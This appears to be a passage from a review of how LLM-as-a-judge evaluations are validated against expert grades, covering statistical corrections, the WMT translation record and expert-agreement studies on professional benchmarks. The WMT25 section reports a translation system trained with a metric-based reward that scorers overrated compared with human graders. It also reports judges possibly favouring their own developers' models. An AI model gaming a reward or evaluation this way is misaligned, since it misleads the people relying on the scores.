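- **Using probabilities.** Instead of a pass-or-fail verdict, the judge supplied the probability it gave to the graded model's answer. With Llama-3.1 405B as judge, this always increased the savings. Labels were worth slightly more than two for Llama-3 70B, but still less than two for GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.
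- **Analysing subjects separately.** A judge that is weaker overall may be stronger in some subjects. With GPT-4 grading Claude, labels were worth less than two in all 57 MMLU subjects. With Claude grading GPT-4, they were worth more than two in 6 of the 57.

These judges are now old, and the tests had answer keys, so the measured savings don't transfer directly to expert work in 2026. The theorem still applies, and an evaluator can check its condition for any new model by comparing the judge's rate of agreement with experts to the model's pass rate on the expert-graded outputs.

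### A saving ratio to track across generations

Gao and colleagues turned this kind of saving into a measure of the judge itself, the Prediction-Powered Saving Ratio. It applies to comparisons between systems that people have graded on the same inputs:

1. For a pair of systems, take the difference between their human grades on each input, and the difference between their automatic scores.
2. Calculate the Pearson correlation between the two sets of differences and square it.
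3. Average the squared correlations over all pairs of systems.

A ratio of 0.4 means the automatic scores reduce the number of human grades needed by about 40%, if there are many more scores than grades. To check this, the researchers repeatedly drew samples from six datasets and counted how many human grades each comparison needed for 80% power. Across the automatic measures in each dataset, the ratio correlated with the total number of grades saved, with coefficients of 0.86 to 0.99.

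The datasets come from the WMT translation competitions of 2022 to 2024. Each has 11 to 17 systems, more than 1,000 inputs and 25 to 35 automatic measures. Most of the measures are older metrics or models trained to score translations, but three datasets include a version of GEMBA, which prompts a general language model to act as judge.

| Dataset | Highest saving ratio | GEMBA's saving ratio | GEMBA's Kendall's tau |
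|---|---|---|---|
| English–German, 2022 | 0.155 | – | – |
| English–Russian, 2022 | 0.135 | – | – |
| Chinese–English, 2022 | 0.093 | – | – |
| English–Chinese, 2023 | 0.186 | 0.090 | 0.85 |
| Japanese–English, 2023 | 0.101 | 0.062 | 0.87 |
| Czech–Ukrainian, 2024 | 0.124 | 0.069 | 0.56 |

The best measure would save only 9% to 19% of the human grades, and GEMBA would save 6% to 9%. On the Japanese–English data, GEMBA ranked the systems much as people did but would save only 6% of the grades. This is possible because tau depends on averages over more than a thousand inputs, while the saving ratio depends on how well the judge predicts differences on single inputs.

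Those differences are hard to predict. Automatic measures can often detect that a sentence is difficult to translate, which helps them predict each system's grade but not which of two systems did better. Grading the same inputs for both systems is still worthwhile, because it removes the effect of difficult inputs from the human grades as well. Gao and colleagues found that grading different inputs for each system instead increased the variance of the human-only estimates by 16% to 181%, depending on the dataset.

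The correction is still useful when it saves few expert grades. Confidence intervals based on GEMBA's scores alone were very narrow, but only about 30% of the nominal 95% intervals contained the true difference. With the correction, close to 95% did, and the intervals were still narrower than those from human grades alone.

An evaluator could calculate the saving ratio for each new generation of models. If it fell from 0.30 to 0.15, a comparison that takes 500 expert grades without a judge would need about 425 with one, up from 350. A change in the ratio therefore shows how many more expert grades are needed when a judge gets worse, which a change in kappa doesn't. Gao and colleagues didn't test the ratio in this way, and the six datasets can't show a trend because their languages, grading methods and automatic measures differ.

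Readers also need to interpret the ratio alongside the judge's other results. Like any correlation, it can fall because the new models are closer in quality. Squaring removes the sign, so a judge that consistently preferred the worse output could have a high ratio. Small samples also inflate the ratio. A judge that scored at random would average a ratio of about 0.02 with 50 graded inputs and 0.001 with 1,000. The values are easier to compare when each generation has the same number of graded inputs.

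### Correcting with the judge's error rates

A different correction starts from the judge's true positive rate, p, and true negative rate, q. If both are known, the evaluator can work back from the share of outputs the judge passes, m, to the model's true pass rate:

true pass rate = (m + q − 1) / (p + q − 1)

Epidemiologists have used this formula, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* proposes using it for judges, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) explains how to estimate p and q from human-graded outputs. In the worked example, the judge passes 83% of the newer model's outputs, so the corrected pass rate is (0.83 + 0.80 − 1) / 0.70, or 90%.

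Prediction-powered inference needs expert grades for every new model. The formula would need far fewer if an evaluator could measure p and q, which describe the judge, once and reuse them. That works only if the judge's verdict depends solely on whether the output is good, and the evidence on stronger models' subtler mistakes suggests that it does not.

In the earlier example based on Qwen2.5-72B, the judge passed 95% of the newer model's outputs, although experts would pass 80%. Correcting that 95% with the older model's rates, 0.90 for p and 0.68 for q, gives (0.95 + 0.68 − 1) / 0.58, or 109%, which is an impossible pass rate. The correction increases the error from 15 points to 29.

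An impossible result reveals the problem, but a smaller error in the rates can produce a believable wrong answer. The formula divides by p + q − 1, so it magnifies such errors more when the judge is weaker. Suppose a model's true pass rate is 90% and the evaluator's value for p is five points too low. The corrected score is then 7 points too high if p + q − 1 is really 0.7, and 30 points too high if it is 0.2.

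*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* tested the reuse of error rates on two MMLU-Pro subjects. Two judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, marked answers from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The table gives p + q − 1 for each combination.

| Subject | Judge | On Gemma 3's answers | On Qwen 2.5's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Mathematics | Gemma 4 31B | 0.64 | 0.67 |
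| Biology | Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| Biology | Gemma 4 31B | 0.18 | 0.53 |

In biology, both judges were much worse at telling right from wrong answers when the answers came from Gemma 3. In one case the study reports, correcting both models with the same rates reversed their order, and the confidence interval excluded the correct order. In the study's simulations, using the same rates for both models could also leave a larger error than not correcting.

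The study recommends checking whether p + q − 1 differs between models before sharing the rates. That check requires expert grades for each model, which removes much of the saving in grades that sharing would bring. It is also imprecise, because the 95% confidence intervals for the differences in the table are 22 to 33 points wide, so an interval that includes zero doesn't show that the rates are the same. When a new model has its own expert grades, the evaluator can use them for prediction-powered inference, which the study found more stable when the judge is weak.

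A plausible range for the judge's error rates can help when expert grades are scarce. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, estimate the model's failure rate and the judge's error rates together, keeping the error rates within bounds set from the expert-graded outputs. For example, if experts failed 20 outputs and the judge rejected 16 of them, the judge's true negative rate would have to lie between about 67% and 87%.

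In tests on toxic comments and unsafe chatbot replies, this reduced the average squared error by up to about 9% compared with existing methods, about the same improvement as adding roughly 10% more expert grades. Setting separate bounds for outputs according to the judge's confidence reduced the error by up to about 30%, with the largest gains when there were few expert grades. The graded models were small or old, including Alpaca-7B and a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, so the gains may differ for current models.

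The bounds on the judge's error rates have to come from the model being graded. Shen and colleagues analysed the simplest case, in which the evaluator fixes these rates in advance, and proved that wrong values cause a bias that more data doesn't remove. When failures are rare, as they are for strong models, a wrong value for how often the judge rejects good outputs does the most damage. Fixed rates can still be useful with a few dozen expert grades, when random error is larger than the bias. As grades accumulate, it becomes better to estimate the rates afresh.

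## Twenty years of repeated human grading in machine translation

Hardly anyone has tested judges against new human grades year after year. Machine translation comes closest, with a long public record of such grades. Its researchers have met annually since 2006 at WMT, a workshop that became a conference in 2016 and last met in Budapest in November 2026. Each year the organisers collect new texts, teams submit translations from their newest systems, and people grade them. In a companion task, the organisers check automatic scorers against the same grades.

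The oldest automatic scorers, such as BLEU and chrF, count the words or characters that a translation shares with a human reference. Later ones, such as COMET and MetricX, are models trained on past human grades. Researchers began using language-model judges in 2023. The earlier years are still relevant because researchers were already arguing about whether scorers fail on the strongest systems.

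### How people grade a translation

WMT has changed its grading method several times. Until 2016 graders ranked several translations of the same text. Since then it has used four protocols:

| Protocol | What the grader does | Where the score comes from | Main use at WMT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct assessment | Rates the translation from 0 to 100 | The rating | Translation task, 2017 to 2023 |
| Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) | Marks each error with its type and severity | A formula, generally −1 for a minor error and −5 for a major one | Testing scorers, from 2021 |
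| Error span annotation (ESA) | Marks minor and major errors, then rates from 0 to 100 | The rating | Translation task, from 2024 |
| Contrastive ESA | Does the same for several translations side by side | The rating | Translation task, 2026 |

A translation with one major error and two minor ones scores −7 under MQM. Under ESA, the grader marks the same three errors and then might give the translation 55 or 75, depending on how serious the errors seem. MQM leaves less to the grader's overall impression, but it is slower and needs specialists.

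Human grades can change with the grading protocol even when the translations stay the same. In *Contrastive ESA*, Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) had professional translators grade ten English–Japanese translations of WMT25 texts, nine by machines and one by a person. The graders saw one, two, three or four translations at a time. Every system's average was 5 to 11 points higher, out of 100, when they saw two at a time than when they saw one. The human translation ranked fifth when graders saw one translation at a time and third when they saw three. A judge whose scores stayed fixed would have appeared to become 5 to 11 points harsher relative to the human graders when the screen showed two translations instead of one.

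Showing graders three translations at once made grading faster and more consistent. Graders took 54 seconds per passage instead of 78, and the average gap between two graders' scores for the same translation fell from 20 points to 17. That gap is still large, since the two best systems in the experiment were less than a point apart. Averages over many passages can separate systems that close, but a single grade is weak evidence of which of two strong translations is better.

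The texts and languages change from year to year too. For WMT25, the organisers used a model to predict how hard each text was to translate, and kept the hardest documents in three of the subject areas. They also had people grade only the half of the passages on which the systems' translations differed most. Recently added languages include Maasai, Bhojpuri and Northern Sámi, for which both systems and scorers have little training data. A scorer's agreement with people can therefore rise or fall between two years for reasons unrelated to the quality of the systems.

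### The argument over top systems, 2019 to 2021

In *Results of the WMT19 Metrics Shared Task*, Ma, Wei and colleagues (2019) recalculated the correlation between scorers and human grades after dropping the weakest systems one by one. For several language pairs, the correlation fell as they dropped more systems, sometimes to zero or below. This looked like evidence that scorers worked on mediocre systems but failed on the best ones, which would have been alarming because translation systems were improving quickly.

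Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020) offered a less alarming explanation in *Tangled up in BLEU*. They calculated correlations for small groups of neighbouring systems throughout the ranking and found them unstable everywhere. Scorers had trouble with any small group of similar systems, but people had looked only at the best ones. With four systems there are only six pairs, so getting one more pair wrong lowers Kendall's tau by 0.33.

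They also showed that a few very bad systems can inflate the correlation across all systems. Suppose the human grades and the scorer's scores for ten systems each have a standard deviation of 1 and are unrelated to each other. Adding one terrible system, ten units below the average on both scales, raises the correlation from 0 to 0.90, even though the scores for the other ten are still unrelated to the human grades. This is range restriction in reverse, so some of the "fall" in 2019 came from correcting a figure that had been too high from the start.

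Neither point shows that the scorers are reliable. If they can't rank systems of similar quality, they are unreliable for the comparisons developers most want to make. But the 2020 analysis changes the diagnosis, because difficulty ranking similar systems can be just as severe when those systems are all poor, and it need not grow as systems improve.

A year later, *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) cast doubt on the human grades themselves. Professional translators used MQM to regrade outputs of the top WMT20 systems for English–German and Chinese–English. These experts could see the whole document, and they ranked the systems quite differently from the crowd workers who had supplied the original grades. They also clearly preferred human translations to machine ones.

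The expert grades also changed the ranking of the scorers, even though the outputs and the scorers were the same. A scorer could rank higher against one set of grades than the other. Some trained metrics agreed with the experts better than the crowd workers did. From 2021, WMT used MQM grades to test scorers for some of its languages, so any comparison of scorers across that year mixes the change in grading standard with any changes in the systems.

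### The first judges

Kocmi and Federmann (2023) introduced the GEMBA judge in *Large Language Models Are State-of-the-Art Evaluators of Translation Quality* and tested it on the WMT22 systems in three language pairs with MQM grades. Language-model judges were already strong at ranking whole systems in this early test. With GPT-4 as the judge, GEMBA ordered 89.8% of system pairs as the experts did, compared with 85.0% for the best trained metric and 70.8% for BLEU.

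Correlations over single translations can also mislead, because a metric can correlate well with human scores just by recognising hard texts. In *Can Automatic Metrics Assess High-Quality Translations?*, Agrawal, Farinhas and colleagues (2024) therefore tested how well metrics compare translations of the same text. They found that current metrics were insensitive to small differences between such translations, especially when the translations were good and similar to each other. They then checked whether metrics could recognise translations in which experts had marked no errors. The metrics often scored these too low or scored flawed translations too high.

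This is better evidence of trouble grading high-quality translations than the 2019 result, because it concerns individual translations and doesn't depend on a few systems. It also fits the 2020 diagnosis, since most comparisons are close when most translations are good.

### WMT25: first with the scorers, lower with people

In August 2025 the organisers published a provisional ranking of that year's systems. It combined scores from two language-model judges, GPT-4.1 and Cohere's Command A, with scores from trained metrics, both those that compare a translation with a human reference and those that don't. Both judges used a GEMBA prompt. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) warned that the ranking might favour systems that generate several translations and use an automatic scorer to choose among them.

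The human grades came out in the autumn, in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025). Shy-hunyuan-MT, a small open-weight system, had come first in the automatic ranking for all but one language pair, but people placed it considerably lower than the top systems. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best system overall and won 14 language pairs.

Shy-hunyuan-MT was a good system. It was the strongest entry in the constrained category, which is limited to smaller models with open weights, and was in that category's winning group for 10 language pairs. But the scorers overrated it, placing it above much larger models almost everywhere.

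Random error can't easily explain a mistake that repeats across so many languages. The organisers concluded that automatic scores are biased, and the most likely source of the bias is training. Shy-hunyuan-MT's developers say they used reinforcement learning with a composite reward meant to bring the system closer to both human preferences and evaluation metrics. A system trained this way learns whatever raises the score, including things people don't value. Nobody has published the decisive test, which would be to train the same system without that reward and see whether the gap between automatic and human scores closes. And because the provisional ranking mixed judges with trained metrics, its failure doesn't show how much of the overrating came from the judges.

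Cohere ran into problems a year later when it used a judge to supply the reward. *North Small Translate* (Kocmi, Bérard and colleagues, 2026) describes training a translation model in five steps, one of which was reinforcement learning with a language-model judge. On WMT25 texts in 14 languages, the model's average GEMBA score was 80.1 before that step and 80.0 after it. Some aspects of quality improved, especially how fully the translations conveyed the source, but quality fell in a few languages with little training data. The team attributes this to the judge's weakness in those languages. A short extra round of training fixed the problem and raised the average to 81.8. These averages also come from a judge, so they may miss errors that the reward judge and the evaluation judge share.

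### WMT25: judges on whole systems and single passages

The companion task tested 48 automatic scorers on the same human grades. Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, found that scorers based on large language models were best at identifying the better of two systems. On single passages they did worse than much older methods, and the top three groups consisted of YiSi-1, chrF and BERTScore, which all compare a translation with a human reference.

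The organisers called the passage-level result surprising and asked for more analysis. The choice of passages may have contributed. The organisers used chrF to select passages for human grading where the systems' translations differed most, which might favour scorers that respond to differences in wording. The older methods also had information from reference translations that many judges did not have.

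Another WMT25 task tested instruction following in 30 languages and included judging as one of its five problem types. Results varied substantially between problem types and between languages, so how well a model judges in English is weak evidence of how well it will judge in, say, Bhojpuri.

Newer judges do better on single passages when they compare translations directly. Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026), in *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, went back to the WMT25 human grades for about 200 passages in each of two language pairs. They drew eight translations of each passage at random and had judges compare every pair in both orders. A change of verdict between the two orders generally counted as a tie. These are the results without extra reasoning by the judge:

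| Scorer | Tau, English–Chinese | Ties | Tau, English–Russian | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.22 | 14% | 0.31 | 11% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.21 | 18% | 0.31 | 17% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.17 | 32% | 0.22 | 31% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.10 | 59% | 0.16 | 54% |
| CometKiwi-23-XXL, a trained metric | 0.05 | 0% | 0.09 | 0% |

This version of tau gives a judge no credit for calling a tie, so it penalises judges that often call ties. From the table, we can roughly work out how often each judge was right when it picked a winner, ignoring the pairs that the experts tied. All four judges were right on 62% or 63% of these pairs for Chinese and 66% to 69% for Russian. The newer judges pick a winner in many more pairs, presumably including harder ones, without losing accuracy. That is an improvement, but when they pick a winner among these translations, they are still wrong about a third of the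 time.

They also often fail to pick the best translation. Picking one of eight at random would succeed 12.5% of the time. For Chinese, Gemini 3.5 Flash succeeded 20% of the time, and GPT-4o-mini, a far older and cheaper model, succeeded 22% of the time. For Russian, Gemini did better, with 36% to GPT-4o-mini's 30%. Some of the failures must come from noise in the human grades, since the best and second-best translations often have nearly the same grade.

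These results don't contradict those of the companion task, because Wu and colleagues compared their judges only with trained metrics that work without a reference. They left out chrF and the other older methods that had scored best on single passages. Their judges were also newer and compared translations in pairs.

Kanojia, Lo and colleagues (*In the Blind*, 2026) examined whether trained metrics can grade the very best WMT25 translations. They took the translation that people had graded highest for each of 1,409 paragraphs in seven language pairs, and correlated those grades with the scores from three metrics. The correlation was 0.50 for MetricX, 0.17 for xCOMET and 0.07 for CometKiwi. They conclude that xCOMET and CometKiwi lose most of their agreement with human grades among top translations, while MetricX keeps more of it.

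MetricX's advantage may be partly an artifact of pooling the languages. The best Icelandic translations averaged 83 out of 100 and the best Chinese ones 99. Across the seven language pairs, MetricX's average scores have a correlation of about 0.8 with the average grades, while the other two metrics' averages correlate negatively with them. A metric could get a good pooled result just by giving lower scores to Icelandic and Estonian, even if it couldn't tell a very good Icelandic translation from an excellent one. MetricX was also the best of the three at ranking whole systems within each language pair, which pooling doesn't affect, but its average tau was only 0.29.

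### 2026: people grade every system

In March 2026, Kocmi (2026) announced in *WMT26 General MT shared task* that people would evaluate every system, with no preselection by automatic metrics. WMT (2026) added on the task's website that the organisers would remove only obviously broken systems and would not produce a provisional automatic ranking. To keep the cost down, they planned to choose what to grade by "dynamic sampling" and to show graders several translations at once.

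The change matters for testing judges as well as for ranking translation systems. In 2025, people graded about 20 systems per language pair, chosen partly by automatic scores. People might never have graded a system that those scores badly underrated, so the record would include the scores' overestimates but not their worst underestimates. The Shy-hunyuan-MT result was an obvious argument for the change, though the organisers didn't say it had prompted their decision.

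The programme in Machine Translate's *WMT26* lists the official findings under the subtitle *Contrastive Dynamic Human Evaluation at Scale*. The companion findings on scorers are subtitled *Compact Open Models are Competitive Quality Evaluators*, which suggests that judging translations well no longer requires the largest commercial models.

WMT has also released the human grades. Kanojia and colleagues count 102,060 graded items for 48 systems, with 561,481 marked errors. In their analysis of 16 language pairs, translations written by people from scratch had the highest average. In 2025, human translations were in the winning group for only six of 15 language pairs. These results don't establish that people have regained their lead over machines, because the graders in 2026 used a new protocol, and a similar change in the Japanese experiment moved the human translation from fifth place to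 third. The languages also differ, and only six of the 16 pairs include human translations.

The same grades can produce different rankings depending on how they are averaged. In this release, a software document can contribute dozens of graded segments, while a video transcript counts as one. Machine translations corrected by people rank eighth when every segment has equal weight and second when every document does. Even if a judge matched the experts' verdict on every segment, its ranking would differ from a published one that used the other average, so anyone testing a judge on these grades should average both sets of scores the same way.

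Kanojia and colleagues had also entered the competition themselves, which gave them an unusually direct test of a scorer on strong translations. They generated up to 26 translations of each document with seven models and mostly let MetricX choose the best. People then graded the choices:

| Source of the chosen translation | Segments | Average human grade | Gap to Gemini 3.1 Pro on the same segments |
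|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4,912 | 81.4 | −1.4 |
| Smaller open-weight models | 2,541 | 65.2 | −17.3 |

On about a third of the segments, MetricX had preferred a translation from a weaker model, and people found it far worse than a leading system's. The texts don't explain the difference, because Gemini 3.1 Pro's own entry scored about the same on both groups of segments. Kanojia and colleagues had warned that developers may tune translation models on the same family of metrics later used to choose among them. Picking the best of up to 26 scores would also produce some of this gap, because it favors translations that the metric overrates.

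An earlier version of the selection, which combined MetricX with CometKiwi, chose about 145 translations in the wrong language out of 3,277, a mistake any speaker of the requested language would have caught. Most were fluent Russian or Ukrainian where the task had asked for Kazakh, Belarusian or Armenian. A simple language check removed them all. These scorers are trained metrics, and a language-model judge given the instructions would probably avoid this error. But it shows that a scorer can fail on newer outputs in ways that its original validation did not test.

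### Is there a decline?

The measure closest to a yearly series is how well a scorer and people agree on the ranking of systems. In the table, the 2022 figure is converted from the share of correctly ordered pairs, and the 2023 and 2024 figures come from the study that introduced the saving ratio.

| Year | Languages | Human grades | Scorer | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Three pairs | MQM | GEMBA with GPT-4 | 0.80 |
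| 2023 | English–Chinese | Direct assessment | GEMBA | 0.85 |
| 2023 | Japanese–English | Direct assessment | GEMBA | 0.87 |
| 2024 | Czech–Ukrainian | ESA | GEMBA | 0.56 |
| 2025 | Average of seven pairs | ESA | MetricX-24 | 0.29 |
| 2026 | Sixteen pairs | Contrastive ESA | chrF, machine-made references | 0.63 |
| 2026 | Six of those pairs | Contrastive ESA | chrF, human references | 0.82 |

The figures in the last column fall steeply from 2023 to 2025 and recover in 2026, but these changes don't show a trend because no two years share the same scorer, languages and grading protocol. Only the GEMBA figures are for a language-model judge, and GEMBA's one apparent drop, in 2024, comes from a single language pair with at most 17 systems.

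The 2026 figures show particularly clearly why results from different years are hard to compare. chrF, one of the crudest scorers in use, ranked the 2026 systems about as well as GEMBA ranked those of 2023. This is probably because people graded nearly every entry in 2026, including weak ones, which made the systems easier to rank. In 2025, automatic scores had already removed many weak systems before human grading.

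So the record neither shows that judges are getting worse as translation systems improve nor rules it out. The same difficulty has recurred with very different scorers. In 2019 they had trouble ranking the best systems, and in 2024 separating good translations of the same text. In 2026 judges such as GPT-5.4 still picked the worse of two WMT25 translations in about a third of their decisions. These results don't establish a constant weakness in scoring the best systems, partly because nobody has repeated the same test and partly because Mathur and colleagues found the same instability among weaker systems of similar quality. But more of the systems people want to compare are now close in quality.

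Shy-hunyuan-MT doesn't fit this explanation, because the scorers ranked it first in many languages, above systems that people considered clearly better. More passages can help a judge that is only imprecise, but here they would have made the wrong ranking look more certain.

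## Professional tasks and disagreement among experts

Translation researchers collect new human grades every year, but other professional fields have a much shorter record, and early results showed only modest agreement between experts and language-model judges. In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) asked ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists to choose between pairs of model answers to 25 prompts in each field. The dietitians agreed with the model judges 68% of the time and the psychologists 64%, compared with about 50% for guessing. In larger benchmarks released since then, specialists set the standard and a model judge can do the routine grading.

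### Four validations

OpenAI's HealthBench tests medical advice with 5,000 health conversations. According to the survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), 262 physicians from 60 countries helped to develop it. OpenAI also built GDPval, a set of work tasks from 44 occupations, and PaperBench, which asks AI agents to replicate machine-learning papers. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) and *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) describe how each benchmark's judge was tested. For mathematical proofs, *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) introduced IMO-ProofBench, which has 60 problems in the style of the International Mathematical Olympiad.

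| Benchmark | Graders | What they graded | Judge | Judge with experts | Experts with each other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Two to five physicians per item | 29,511 judgments on 3,671 conversations | Gemma 4 31B, in a 2026 retest | F1 of 0.698 | F1 of 0.672 |
| GDPval | Specialists in each occupation | Seven models' work on 208 tasks | A GPT-5-based judge | 65.7% | 70.8% |
| PaperBench | Human experts | Partial replications of five papers | o3-mini | F1 of 0.83 | Not in the main text |
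| IMO-ProofBench | Human experts | 840 proofs from 14 models | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Correlation of 0.93 to 0.96 | Not in the main text |

Each row uses a different measure, so figures can be compared only within a row. F1 combines the share of a grader's positive verdicts that are correct with the share of actual positives that the grader finds.

The HealthBench figures come from *MeditronFO* (2026), a study of medical language models. It compared Gemma with each physician, and each physician with the others who had labelled the same item. Gemma matched the physicians slightly better than they matched each other. But it also gave one model, gpt-oss-120b, a score 6.9 points higher than the one OpenAI published using the original GPT-4.1 judge, and 11.6 points higher on the hard questions. The extra leniency was on criteria written for individual conversations. The comparison with physicians did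 not test these, because the physicians' labels cover only a separate group of "consensus" criteria.

In GDPval, experts compared a model's work with a human professional's without being told which was which, and each comparison took over an hour. A tie counts as half an agreement with either winner, so a judge that called every comparison a tie would score at least 50%. Agreement also depends strongly on how good the model is. Experts preferred GPT-4o's work to the professional's 12.5% of the time, so a judge that always chose the professional would agree with them on roughly 88% of those comparisons. For GPT-5, which experts preferred 39% of the time, the same judge would agree on about 61%. Patwardhan and colleagues found that both agreement rates were highest for the weakest models, as expected from this arithmetic.

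The gap between the two rates is more informative. It was smallest when the judge graded models from companies other than OpenAI, and larger for capable OpenAI models. The paper links this to evidence that models favour their own responses. *QEDBENCH* (2026), a benchmark of university-level proofs, tested for the same bias while controlling for the experts' scores and each judge's general strictness. It found a negligible effect, much smaller than the differences in leniency between areas of mathematics. The bias may therefore depend on the task.

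PaperBench breaks each replication into small requirements that a submission passes or fails. Starace and colleagues tested its judge on partial replications written from scratch or adapted from the original authors' code. It's unclear how well these represent the work of strong agents. The best agent in the paper's main comparison scored only 21%. The judge also reads only the ten files it ranks as most relevant to a requirement, so it could miss more in a stronger agent's larger codebase.

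The correlations for proofs are high, but they compare the average scores of 14 models, one of which was far ahead. On the 30 advanced problems, Gemini Deep Think scored 65.7% and the next best model 37.6%. Deep Think alone accounts for about three fifths of the variance in the experts' scores, so a judge could get much of its 0.93 correlation just by rating Deep Think the best.

Grading individual proofs is harder. Luong and colleagues also released 1,000 expert-graded proofs, divided about equally among four categories from "correct" to "incorrect". The most accurate judge, o3, put 54% of the proofs in the right category, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. These judges had no reference solution or marking guidelines, both of which the IMO-ProofBench judge had.

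### Why repeats are rare

The papers that introduced GDPval, PaperBench and IMO-ProofBench don't report repeating the validation on later models' outputs. Luong and colleagues came closest by also comparing their judge with experts on 170 internal systems from their olympiad project. The correlation on the advanced problems was 0.87, down from 0.93. Systems from one project are probably closer in quality than models from many companies, which may explain the drop.

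Later studies have reused the stored grades to test newer judges. MeditronFO did this for HealthBench, and *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) did it for the 1,000 graded proofs. The proof study found that cheap judges were as accurate as frontier ones at pass-or-fail grading when they had a reference solution. Retests on old outputs like these can't show whether a judge recognises the mistakes of newer models.

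Properly repeating an agreement check requires new expert grades, which take a lot of time to collect. For *EuroExec*, Arnal, Denfir and colleagues (2026) recruited 47 specialists in European finance, marketing, business and product management. The specialists wrote 413 questions based on cases from their own work, and two of them graded each answer from six models, including Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. One expert needed about five hours to grade the six answers to a question, and the whole study took more than 4,000 hours. Arnal and colleagues warn that adding newer models will become less feasible as they lose access to these experts. Eventually they would have to repeat the whole study with new people.

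A new panel of experts would bring its own standards. To see how much this might matter, Arnal and colleagues calculated the results separately for the ten strictest and the ten most lenient experts. Both groups ranked the models in nearly the same order, but the strict group didn't clearly separate Fable 5 from GPT-5.5. A new panel would probably be good enough for a rough ranking, but to detect a change of a few points in the judge's agreement with experts, it would also have to regrade some of the old answers.

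A repeat could be smaller than the original, because 100 questions were typically enough in EuroExec to separate every model from its neighbour in the ranking at the 1% significance level. Grading six models' answers to 100 questions, with two experts per answer, would take about 1,000 hours.

### When experts disagree with each other

Arnal and colleagues also had DeepSeek V4 Pro grade all the answers as a judge. The experts and the judge each ranked the six answers in three ways, and the table gives the average Kendall's tau between their rankings.

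| Ranking based on | Two experts | Judge and one expert |
|---|---|---|
| Direct preference | 0.34 | 0.47 |
| Rubric scores | 0.35 | 0.48 |
| Checklist of required points | 0.43 | 0.51 |

The judge agreed with individual experts more than the experts agreed with each other. Arnal and colleagues call this an artifact, because the judge exaggerated the differences between models. On the five-point rubric, Fable 5 averaged 4.54 from the judge and 4.14 from the experts, while Mistral Large averaged 2.72 from the judge and 3.04 from the experts. But Kendall's tau uses only the order of the answers, so widening the gaps between scores would not raise it.

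Noise in the experts' grades is a more likely explanation. If each expert's scores combine a shared view with independent noise, and the correlation between two experts is r, then a judge that reproduced the shared view exactly would have a correlation of √r with each expert, which is higher than r. If the scores are also roughly normal, the tau of 0.35 between experts corresponds to an r of 0.52, and the perfect judge would have a correlation of 0.72 with each expert, or a tau of about 0.51. DeepSeek reached 0.48, so under these assumptions its rankings agreed with the experts' about as closely as the noise allowed. Its scores were still too spread out, and someone using them to measure progress would overstate the gap between Mistral Large and Fable 5 by about two thirds.

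In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) found that language-model judges agreed with each other much more than with people. They had GPT-5.4 analyse 22 freedom-of-expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights, using three prompts. Three senior law students and three model judges (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro) rated how thoroughly GPT-5.4 handled each of four legal steps, compared with the Court's reasoning. Agreement on Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance, was 0.41 among the model judges and 0.09 among the students. The model judges' rank correlations with the students' average ratings ranged from 0.16 to 0.33.

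Raina and colleagues describe the students' low alpha as an artifact of a narrow range. Most ratings were near the top of the scale, and 87% were within a point of each other. The narrow range helps explain the low alpha, but it doesn't make the grades more informative. An alpha of 0.09 means the students disagreed 91% as much as they would have if someone had shuffled their grades. Averaging three such graders gives a reliability of only about 0.23, so even a perfect judge would correlate with their average at only about √0.23, or 0.48. GPT-5.5's correlation of 0.33 looks less weak compared with that maximum.

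But the students' noise doesn't explain everything. If the judges agreed with each other only because of what they share with the students, their agreement would be roughly 0.25, not 0.41. They seem to share something else as well, which could be a bias or a real quality that the students overlooked. These are rough estimates from 22 cases, and the pattern didn't hold for conciseness, where alpha was 0.08 among the judges and 0.11 among the students.

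A larger study found the same pattern with weaker judges. *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (Alali, Ocampo and Ceolin, 2026) tested 12 open-weight judges on 1,400 human-written replies to hateful messages. Experts had scored the replies for relevance, coherence, aggressiveness and suitability. The highest kappa between a judge and the experts was 0.19 for single replies, 0.25 for direct comparisons of two replies, and 0.35 when the researchers inferred the preference between two replies from their separate scores. On coherence, OLMo 2 32B and Llama 3.3 70B agreed with each other at 0.76, but neither exceeded 0.21 with the experts.

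Four of the judges gave every reply the lowest score in 47 of their 48 tests, so some of these failures are more basic than a difference of opinion. The experts gave 95% of the replies 1 or 2 out of 5 for coherence, which is puzzling because the dataset treats these replies as its gold standard. Such uniformly low scores leave little variation for a judge to match, and the judges may have understood the scale differently from the experts. Since people wrote all the replies, the study also can't show what happens when models improve.

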